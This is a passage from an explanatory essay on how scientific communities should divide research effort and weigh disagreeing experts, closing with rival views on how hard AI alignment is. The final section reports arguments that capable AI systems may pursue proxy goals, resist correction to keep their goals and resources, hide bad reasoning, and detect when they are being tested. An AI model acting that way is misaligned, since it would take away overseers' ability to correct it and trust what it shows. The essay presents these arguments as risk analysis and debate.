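| 10 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.20 |

The twentieth researcher on the favourite adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the community's chance of success, while the first researcher on the long shot adds 3.6. The community should therefore move some researchers to the long shot, even if everyone agrees that the favourite is three times as promising.

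Kitcher's general formula for the best number on the favourite is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly the methods respond to extra people. Here k is 1/5 and the formula gives about 12.7, so the best whole number is 13.

The best way to divide researchers depends on how many there are as well as on the odds. In a group of five, everyone should work on the favourite. In a group of 20, four should work on a long shot with at most a 5% chance of success, though this raises the chance of an answer only from 58.9% to 60.3%.

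### Rewards for being first

Someone still has to volunteer for the long shot, and Kitcher suggests that ambition can motivate researchers to do so when a concern for truth might not. Suppose that whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and that everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With all 20 on the favourite, each has a 2.9% chance of the prize. A researcher who moves alone to the long shot has a 3.6% chance, so moving improves their odds. A second researcher also gains by moving, but after that nobody gains by switching. The resulting 18 to 2 split achieves about half of the possible improvement.

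In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens makes a related argument about how science actually gives credit. The priority rule credits only the first person to make a discovery, regardless of effort or talent. Researchers therefore weigh a programme's odds against the credit they could expect if it succeeded. The most promising programme attracts the most people, but not everyone. Strevens argues that this tends to distribute researchers efficiently.

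Ambition works less well if a method needs a critical mass. Suppose each method needs five researchers to reach its full chance of success, and the first achieves little. With one of the S-shaped curves Kitcher uses, a researcher who moves to the long shot alone has a 2.1% chance of the prize, but one who stays with the other 19 has a 3% chance, so nobody moves alone. If two move together, each has a 3.5% chance. Others then have reason to follow until the split is 15 to 5, and the community's chance of an answer rises from 60% to 80%. Kitcher concludes that laboratory heads who can move several people at once can help.

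The incentive also depends on pioneers getting the credit. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that credit often goes to whichever discoverer people happen to hear about first. Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics in 1935, but the credit went to John Bell, who found it independently in 1964. Hanson similarly holds that contrarians often lose the credit even when they win. In the original example, a researcher who expected to lose more than about a fifth of the credit would stay with the favourite.

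Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the priority rule also discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments, since whoever comes second gets little or no credit. That weakens Kitcher's assumption that everyone can recognise a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) adds that the desire for credit can draw too many people to hopeless hypotheses.

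### Keeping a good option alive

Kitcher assumes that researchers know the odds in advance, but in practice they have to learn them by trying, and if everyone drops an idea, no new evidence about it appears. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this danger, using stomach ulcers as his example. A 1954 study examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, so most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But the study used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later found that bacteria are the main cause, and shared a 2005 Nobel Prize for it.

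An earlier version of Zollman's model, from 2007, is easier to describe. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains it with doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives the drug she currently prefers to 1,000 patients. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

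When the drugs are this similar, the new drug will by chance cure fewer than half of a doctor's 1,000 patients in about 46% of rounds. If all the doctors see all the results, an early bad run can persuade everyone to return to the old drug, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the doctors form a ring in which each hears from only two neighbours, a bad run persuades fewer people and the rest go on testing. Zollman found that rings took longer to agree but were more often right. In the 2010 model, stubborn starting beliefs could also protect the better option. But combining stubbornness with limited communication worked badly, because the groups often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

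Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that limited communication helps only in a narrow range of conditions, mainly when groups are small, data is scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. In a group of ten, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. With 100 people and the original 50.1%, the ring always found the better option, but the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average instead of 1,977.

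Even under those conditions, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies than keeping people uninformed. Some researchers can keep testing an option that looks worse, or the group can demand more evidence before dropping it, and everyone can still use all the data. They found that the need for some temporary diversity of opinion held up much better across models than the benefit of isolation. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help groups, including people's slowness to change their behaviour, work by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer.

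Neural networks seem to have survived as a minority approach more through stubbornness than through isolation. The groups that kept working on them knew the majority's results, and had university posts and some CIFAR money to support them.

### How to read a backer's odds

In Zollman's model, people always work on whatever they think is best, so a worse option survives only if somebody overestimates it. In Kitcher's model, however, a researcher seeking a prize can agree with everyone else about the odds and still be better off moving to the long shot. People outside a model can also work on something they consider a long shot. Christiano, for example, gives his own centre about a 10% chance of reaching its main goals.

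Kitcher thought it was not enough to distinguish belief from pursuit, because a person who wants only to hold true beliefs seems to have good reason to work on the likelier theory. Working on the less likely one makes sense for someone who cares what the community finds out, or who wants the prize. People can persist with an idea without being overconfident, but many probably find it easier just to believe in it.

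This affects how outsiders should read the odds that backers give. Suppose 100 researchers judge an idea. Sixty give it a 5% chance, thirty give it 10% and ten give it 40%, so the average is 10%. If only those last ten work on the idea, an outsider who consults only the people who know it best will hear 40%. Those ten may have seen something the others missed. But the outsider would also hear a high estimate if the differences between the researchers were pure noise, because the people who overestimate an idea most are the most likely to choose it. Backers also have to persuade funders and students, which gives them a reason to state high odds.

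It therefore makes sense to discount the odds backers give their own idea, while still taking their evidence seriously. The same applies to people who work on the favoured approach, since they chose it too. Estimates from informed people with no stake in either approach are more useful, but can be hard to find.

### The hardware lottery

The available machines also affect which ideas people pursue. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Training a neural network is largely a matter of multiplying big tables of numbers, which graphics cards do faster than ordinary processors. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and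 four graphics cards.

Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master Lisp or Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Several specialised machines of the 1980s, including those of the Fifth Generation project, also favoured logic.

In Kitcher's terms, unsuitable hardware makes a method respond more slowly to effort. Suppose the long shot now needs four researchers to do what one could do with better machines, so that m/5 in the formula becomes m/20. The best split barely changes, from 13 on the favourite and 7 on the long shot to 14 and 6. But a researcher who moves alone to the long shot now has only a 1% chance of the prize, against 2.9% for staying, so nobody moves. Bad hardware can therefore leave nobody working on a method that the community would still want some people to pursue. The loss here is modest, since the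 best split gives a 61.5% chance of an answer and leaving everyone on the favourite gives 58.9%.

Hooker expected the problem to get worse as chips became more specialised. By her figures, a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. It pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years, so designers build for established methods. She cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the accelerators built for standard networks. This supports the suspicion that hardware held back capsule networks, though Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

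*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI. Chips tuned for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. This is a reason to expect AI research to narrow, but it doesn't show that it has. The worry about private firms' influence in the 2022 survey of language researchers may be a sign of narrowing, but the survey measured opinions rather than what people worked on.

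Counting papers on each approach would not settle whether research has become too narrow, because if one method is better, most people should use it. The number of people working on an alternative can also matter more than their share. One percent of the 6,323 researchers who qualified for that survey would be 63 people, which may be enough for an idea that needs only mathematics and small experiments but too few for one that needs its own chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms and software for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, partly because this gives manufacturers a market to build for.

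### Decisions that cannot be divided

Spreading effort makes sense when a failed method costs little more than the time of the people who tried it, and when everyone can adopt a method that works. Kitcher noticed that it makes less sense when acting soon is valuable. In his model of two rival theories, one of which is true, dividing the community is better if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the likelier and the less likely theory, and p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. If everyone works on one theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false. Settling the question by working on both gains it a smaller amount, u₂. Suppose p is 0.8 and u₂ is three-quarters of u₁, so the left side is 0.6 × u₁. Dividing the community is then better if the theories' probabilities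 are 60% and 40%, but not if they are 90% and 10%.

Decisions about safety differ even more from the original example. A laboratory can put 13 people on one method and seven on another, but it can't release an AI system in the same proportions, and a wrong judgment may harm people who had no part in it. A safety method with a 5% chance of working may deserve four of 20 researchers, but a developer that relied on it alone would have a 95% chance of having no working safeguard. Kitcher also assumed that people could recognise a right answer, but a flawed safety method can appear to work until it fails, so the developer might not find out in time.

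Funding dissenters' research doesn't commit anyone to giving their views equal weight when deciding whether to release a system. That decision should depend on how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. If there is a 5% chance that the release would cause a disaster, and the disaster would be more than 19 times as bad as a safe release would be good, the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit, whether or not anyone is researching the danger.

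## How far to trust a confident minority

Whether to release a risky AI system depends partly on how likely a disaster is, and experts may disagree widely about that. Suppose nine researchers put the chance at 5% and one puts it at 95%, for an average of 14%. At 14%, the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit if a disaster would be more than about six times as bad as a safe release would be good. Without the tenth researcher, the estimate is 5%, and a disaster would have to be more than 19 times as bad. The decision can therefore depend on how much weight the tenth researcher gets.

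### Three ways to combine ten opinions

The 14% is the mean of the ten probabilities. Another method averages the log odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds. A probability of 5% has odds of 1 to 19 and log odds of −2.94, and 95% has log odds of +2.94. The average is

(9 × (−2.94) + 2.94) / 10 = −2.36

which converts back to a probability of about 9%. The median, or middle estimate, is 5%. The three methods also respond differently if the tenth researcher becomes even more confident:

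| Tenth researcher's estimate | Mean | Average of log odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.0% | 8.7% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 14.5% | 12.4% | 5% |
| 99.9999% | 14.5% | 22.0% | 5% |

Averaging probabilities limits how far one person can move the result. Averaging log odds gives extra weight to extreme confidence, and a single person who claims complete certainty pulls the answer to 100%. The median ignores a lone outlier, however good the outlier's reasons are.

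None of these methods accounts for why the researchers disagree, which can matter more than the choice of method. Suppose all ten started at 5%, and the tenth then ran an experiment whose result was 361 times as probable if a disaster was coming. By Bayes' rule, the tenth researcher's odds rise from 1:19 to 19:1, or 95%. The other nine haven't seen the result yet, and they should move to 95% too when they do.

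Suppose instead that all ten started at 50% and each made a separate, independent observation. Nine of the observations were 19 times as likely if the system was safe, and one was 19 times as likely if it wasn't. The tenth observation cancels one of the nine, and the remaining eight reduce the chance of disaster to about one in 17 billion. The same ten estimates can therefore justify almost any conclusion, so an outsider should find out what the tenth researcher knows before averaging them.

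### Followers are not extra witnesses

Suppose the tenth researcher writes a persuasive book, and nine readers adopt the 95% figure without checking the argument. Ten of the 19 people now say 95%. The mean rises from 14% to 52% and the median from 5% to 95%, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.

A follower who would have agreed whether or not the argument was sound adds no evidence that it is. Readers who check the argument add a little. If they accept 90% of sound arguments from an author they admire and 60% of unsound ones, one reader's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But several readers may all miss the same mistake, so an outsider can't simply multiply their ratios. This makes it harder to decide how far to defer to Yudkowsky, since many people who share his pessimism learned the arguments from him.

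People in the majority also copy their opinions from others. Pascal Fua avoided neural networks for years because people had told him they didn't work. If nine researchers gave a bet a 5% chance of success and a tenth gave it 95%, but the nine had all taken their estimate from the same supervisor, there would be only two independent opinions, and their mean would be 50%.

People who never copy each other can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same papers and had similar training. If each person's estimate has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of n people is

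σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 100 people's estimates reduces the error by 90% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 29% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more people barely helps.

### The equal-weight view

The researchers themselves have to decide whether to change their minds. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. He counts two people as peers on a question if, before thinking it through, they would expect each to be equally likely to be right in a disagreement.

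Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races. Each starts by thinking the other is an equally good judge, and they compare verdicts without learning the official results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70, so she would have strong evidence that she was the better judge simply from noticing that they disagreed. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that she should be only 50% confident each time.

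The argument assumes that she must set aside her own view of a race when judging which of them got it wrong. David Christensen has long defended this kind of independence, and his *Disagreement as evidence* (2009) identifies it as a key principle that divides philosophers on this subject. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the "Equal Weight View"?*, quote his best-known example, in which five friends split a restaurant bill equally after adding a 20% tip. One calculates that each owes $43, and another gets $45. If the two are usually equally good at sums, neither has much reason to trust their own answer over the other's.

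Some answers are too strange to deserve equal weight. If two friends work out the cost of a modest dinner and one gets $28 while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably stay confident. According to Elga, this is because she would have expected before doing the sum that if her friend's answer looked absurd to her, her friend had made a mistake. But if her friend finds $28 just as absurd, and each has been wrong in about half of similar past cases, she should consider them equally likely to be right.

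The view seems to require people to suspend judgment on nearly every controversial question, since thoughtful people disagree about them all. Elga replies that opponents in such disputes rarely count each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. Ann already thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she would expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too.

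This reply lets people keep their convictions, but it also gives a minority an easy way to dismiss the majority. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may also disagree with most researchers about how training shapes a system's goals, and can cite that disagreement as a reason not to treat them as peers. The researchers can do the same. Elga accepts that his view gives no definite answer when a disagreement is deep enough. His view is most useful for narrow questions on which both sides have track records that neither disputes.

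### Why the evidence still counts

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly (2011) objects that the equal-weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20% for a hypothesis. One peer arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, so the peer who read the evidence correctly has to revise as much as the one who misread it.

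Two people can also make the same kind of mistake. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30% confidence in a claim, but one peer says 70% and the other 90%. If they split the difference, they agree on 80%, and the equal-weight view says this is now the reasonable estimate. Kelly doubts that two errors can produce a reasonable belief so easily. He compares other people's opinions to litmus paper, since both are evidence because they tend to vary with the facts, and he sees no reason for opinions to make the rest of the evidence irrelevant.

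Kelly doesn't think people should ignore their peers. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof of a famous conjecture, but whose colleagues all independently examine it and reject it. She should become less confident, because she knows she could have made a mistake she can't see. Kelly calls his position the total evidence view, since it counts both the original evidence and peers' opinions of it. As more independent peers weigh in, their opinions count for more and eventually outweigh the original evidence.

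A defender of equal weight can reply that Kelly's advice is hard to follow. The person who misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as the one who read it correctly, so both will think they are entitled to adjust their views less. Kelly grants that people can't always tell how good their own reasoning is, but holds that they have some ability to do so.

How well people in a minority can tell whether they are right depends on the kind of evidence they have. In 1969, someone who had worked through Minsky and Papert's parity proof had good reason to believe the theorem, whatever other researchers thought. The same person had much less reason to trust their conjecture about networks with several layers, which rested on intuition. Today, if a computer has verified a mathematician's proof, her colleagues' doubts should count for very little. Outsiders who can't assess the evidence have only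 the experts' opinions to go on, so Kelly's view and Elga's have much the same implications for them.

### Epistemic modesty

Gregory Lewis goes further in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that people should nearly always base their beliefs almost entirely on what their peers and better-informed people believe, and give their own opinion no more weight than that of any one peer.

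Lewis's first premise is symmetry. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is equally good at identifying trees, is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%. Over thousands of such trees, averaging their estimates would give a lower average error than always siding with Adam or always with Beatrice. Adam has no better reason than the outsider to favour his own estimate. The second premise is that errors partly cancel, so a group's average is usually more accurate than a typical member. The third is that on most subjects some people have studied far longer than others. Lewis compares an expert's opinion to an atomic clock and an amateur's to a sundial, which you don't need if you can see the clock.

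The symmetry premise fails if Adam has evidence that Beatrice lacks, and errors cancel poorly if people share them. Averaging can also give the wrong answer when people agree. One commenter on the essay imagines someone who is 95% sure of a claim and meets a peer who is 94.9% sure based on separate evidence. Averaging makes the first person slightly less confident, although the peer's evidence should make her more confident. If both started at 50%, their combined evidence should make both 99.7% sure by Bayes' rule. The commenter prefers to multiply people's odds, which works in this case but would count the evidence twice if both had read the same papers.

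Critics of expert opinion often argue that a field is biased or badly run. Lewis responds by asking how the critic is any better. An amateur economist may have the same political bias as the professionals and know less economics. Even if the critic shows that one group of experts is unreliable, another group, such as well-informed people outside the field, may also reject the critic's view. Someone with a new argument should estimate how far it would move the experts, then show it to them and see whether it does. This is good advice, but it assumes the experts will consider the argument, and reviewers who rejected papers for using neural networks gave those papers little consideration.

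Modesty will sometimes make people slow to accept a correct minority view. Lewis accepts this because he thinks contrarians are wrong more often than right. He compares the best contrarians to venture capitalists, who do better than chance but still lose most of their bets. When one of the best contrarians disputes a consensus, others should trust the consensus somewhat less but not adopt the contrarian's view.

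If everyone deferred to the consensus, nobody would discover anything. Lewis therefore distinguishes a person's "credence by my lights" from the credence they hold all things considered. Researchers can develop their own model and argue for it in public while still acting on the consensus. He also wants them to report their credence by their own lights, not the all-things-considered one. Suppose Adam says 80%, and Beatrice and Charlie each privately think 40%. The average is 53%. If Beatrice has already adjusted to 60% because of Adam and reports that instead, the average rises to 60% because Adam's opinion is counted twice.

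Applying all this takes a lot of judgment. At the philosopher Carl Shulman's urging, Lewis listed some of his own credences, including 10% for the existence of God and one in 100,000 for cold fusion. To reach 10%, he discounted the views of ordinary believers because those views weren't formed independently, and those of philosophers of religion because belief had drawn them to the subject. Someone who chose different discounts could get a very different number. Modesty is also hard to apply to itself. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal-weight view is itself disputed among philosophers, and Lewis admits that most philosophers he knows of reject strong modesty. He exempts the rule from itself, an exception he calls inelegant.

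Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior*, the approach that Muehlhauser adapted, is less demanding. You start from what trustworthy people believe and update in ways they would accept. Suppose they give an idea odds of 1 to 100, and a dissenter finds evidence that seems to have a likelihood ratio of 100. If the trustworthy people would put the ratio at 5 after looking carefully, the dissenter should move to odds of 1 to 20, or about 5%, rather than to even odds. Dissenters have to guess how others would respond, and they can easily guess in their own favor. But the approach does let good evidence outweigh the view of a majority that hasn't seen it.

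### The surprisingly popular method

A minority may know something that the majority doesn't. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy described a way to detect this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They ask people for their own answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. They then pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

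Their example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people wrongly say yes, because it is a large, famous city, and expect most others to say yes too. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to get it wrong. Suppose 65% say yes and predict on average that 80% will agree, while 35% say no and predict on average that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 76.5%, well above the actual 65%. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, so the method picks it.

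The reasoning behind the method also applies to technical disputes. Suppose everyone knows that an unpopular idea will convince 30% of researchers if it is true and 10% if it is false. Nobody is sure which, so each person predicts a share between 10% and 30%. If the actual share is 30%, it exceeds the average prediction and the idea is probably true, even though 70% reject it. A share of 10% would be below the average prediction, and the idea would probably be false. Prelec and colleagues found that the method made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote across tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices.

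Choosing the surprisingly popular answer can fail when people don't know how common an opinion is. Suppose 10% of researchers back a false idea and correctly predict that 10% will agree, while the rest have barely heard of it and predict 4%. The average prediction is 4.6%, so the idea is surprisingly popular and the method picks it. If its backers were louder and the other researchers predicted 20%, the method would reject it. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, doubt about scaling was surprisingly popular, but the respondents may have misjudged their colleagues. The method also works only if somebody has relevant knowledge. People can know the capital of Pennsylvania, but it is much less clear that anyone knows how an unprecedented technology will turn out.

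### A tournament on existential risk

Past accuracy might show whom to trust when nobody can check the answer yet. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was partly a test of this. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and most of the others were experts on the risks. They forecast events over the following years and decades, exchanged arguments and could revise their answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these outcomes with the forecasts.

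Both groups badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. They had also been asked about three standard tests of language models:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
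| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would make all four together about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' forecasts would. But all four depended on the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

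The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Both groups expected clean technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts may have understood AI better, or just expected faster progress in every technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

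Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and helped more than choosing between superforecasters and experts. Even so, the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

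The two groups disagreed much more about the long run. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so an outsider could not have chosen between these estimates by finding the most accurate participants.

This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. The participants were all fairly skilled, which makes any effect of skill harder to see, and 38 questions is a small sample. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone can do well on these by expecting little to change, which is poor practice for judging whether something unprecedented will happen. A track record is still a good reason to prefer these forecasters to the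 public, but for deciding which of them to trust on extinction, its likelihood ratio is so far close to one. A record on questions about AI should count for more than one on hydrogen prices, but someone can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about whether it will be dangerous.

### What newer panels expected

The institute now surveys AI experts and superforecasters regularly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. A proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If the yearly chance had been constant, a 60% chance by the end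 of 2040 would imply only about a 7% chance of success by November 2026.

The median also hides considerable disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for about half the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Nearly all the forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims that superintelligence was imminent. Those executives were a confident minority relative to the panel, and they had an obvious commercial interest in being believed.

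The panel has since moved somewhat in their direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey in which panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters now expected it slightly sooner than the experts did, with a median year of 2047 compared with 2050. In this survey, AGI meant AI that could outperform highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost.

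Even these forecasts may have been too cautious. When the survey opened, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast was that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

The two groups' new agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2022, because both have now seen the same surprises. Still, someone who used the panel's 2025 median to dismiss the company heads' views on the speed of progress should have moved somewhat closer to those views since then. The surprises are much weaker evidence about whether people will be able to control the systems, because fast progress was likely whether or not alignment is hard.

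## How hard AI alignment is: the rival claims

People who agree about how fast AI is improving can still disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. Some researchers think the field has basically solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, while others expect a failure that kills everyone.

### From steam engines to P versus NP

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph that compares the difficulty of alignment with that of other problems. At the easy end, alignment is trivial. One step up, it resembles the steam engine, which engineers improved by trial and error long before there was a good theory of heat. The Apollo programme is harder still. It took years of organised effort and careful testing, because a spacecraft on its way to the Moon can't stop for repairs. P versus NP, a question in theoretical computer science that had been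 unsolved for half a century, is at the hard end. The graph has three curves, including one for Anthropic's view, and each shows belief spread over the range of difficulty.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, uses the graph in Hubinger (2025), *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, he puts the problem at the trivial or steam-engine level and doesn't expect them to fail. But he still thinks an Apollo-sized problem is very possible. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

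Someone can expect alignment to be fairly easy and still see a large risk. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is trivial, a 40% chance that it is as hard as the steam engine, 25% for Apollo and 5% for P versus NP. Suppose they also put developers' chance of failure at those levels at 1%, 10%, 60% and 100%. The overall chance of failure is then about 24%, and about four-fifths of it comes from the two harder levels, which this person thinks are unlikely.

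Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, thinks alignment is possible in principle but doubts that people will find the necessary ideas in time. In 2022 he wrote that if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, within six months. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case for pessimism in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A shorter version, MIRI's *The Problem*, puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Critics have attacked all four of the argument's main premises.

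### Training does not install the intended goals

Training changes a network until its outputs score well, so it shapes behaviour directly and goals only indirectly. MIRI points out that a system could pass an ethics test without having human values. Its main analogy is evolution, which favoured whatever spread people's genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat rather than a desire to spread genes. Those tastes led to good nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects a superintelligence to end up with similar stand-ins for what its developers wanted, and expects them to fail as the system becomes more capable.

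Paul Christiano thinks evolution is a weak analogy for AI training, because people can shape training deliberately. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he suggests animal breeding instead. If someone had bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have stayed that way across the present range of human behaviour. He expects even careful breeding would plausibly break down eventually, but only far beyond current human abilities, which is perhaps a long enough delay to matter.

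A related argument, based on counting, is that many goals besides the intended one fit good behaviour in training, so the network has probably learned one of the others. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise at all. A network with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 possible input patterns. Suppose it learns the right yes-or-no label for 1,000 of them. There are 2²⁴ (about 17 million) ways to label the other 24, and only one is entirely correct. If training chose among these at random, the network would get about half of the 24 right. Real networks usually do much better on new patterns, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

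This reply defeats the argument from counting alone but doesn't establish which goals training favours. "Do what the evaluators want" and "do what makes the evaluators give a high score" lead to the same behaviour in nearly every training example. Christiano accepts that a very wide range of motives would lead a sufficiently capable system to score well, because a high score protects its influence.

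The behaviour of today's models is the most direct evidence against the premise. Pope has since told the podcast host Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved". Hubinger also thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. He said he would probably pick what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a typical human would want.

Hubinger remains worried because he thinks developers have met only the easy version of the problem, in which people can still read what a model has done and judge whether it was acceptable. When models have behaved badly, they have often written out their bad reasoning. He expects more capable models to hide it better, and there are already signs that models are getting better at telling when they are being tested. If good behaviour from today's models were 90% likely when alignment is easy and 70% likely when it is hard, observing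 it would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, has a similar worry. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Sparrow was a weak model from around 2022, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he thinks AI companies are relying on this too heavily. In a November 2026 debate, the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil also disagreed about how much the niceness of current AIs indicates about future ones (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

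### Superhuman systems will pursue goals of their own

MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome. An AI can do this without feelings or desires like a person's. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. MIRI thinks any system that can complete long, complicated projects in the real world must have much the same persistence. Staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and having more resources help with almost any goal, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist the people trying to correct it.

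The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that being intelligent is different from wanting power, so there is no reason to expect an intelligent machine to want to dominate anyone. MIRI can agree that intelligence alone doesn't produce a desire for power, because its argument is that power is useful for reaching most other goals. Pinker's point would defeat that argument only if superintelligent systems had no long-term goals, or had goals that included staying under human control.

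Pinker also objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing until it becomes omniscience. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his own argument relies only on the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He adds that AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training. This is a good answer to the claim that AI can't become generally more capable than people. But it doesn't show what goals a more capable AI would have, and Pinker's point about experiments is still a reason to doubt that such a system could master the physical world overnight.

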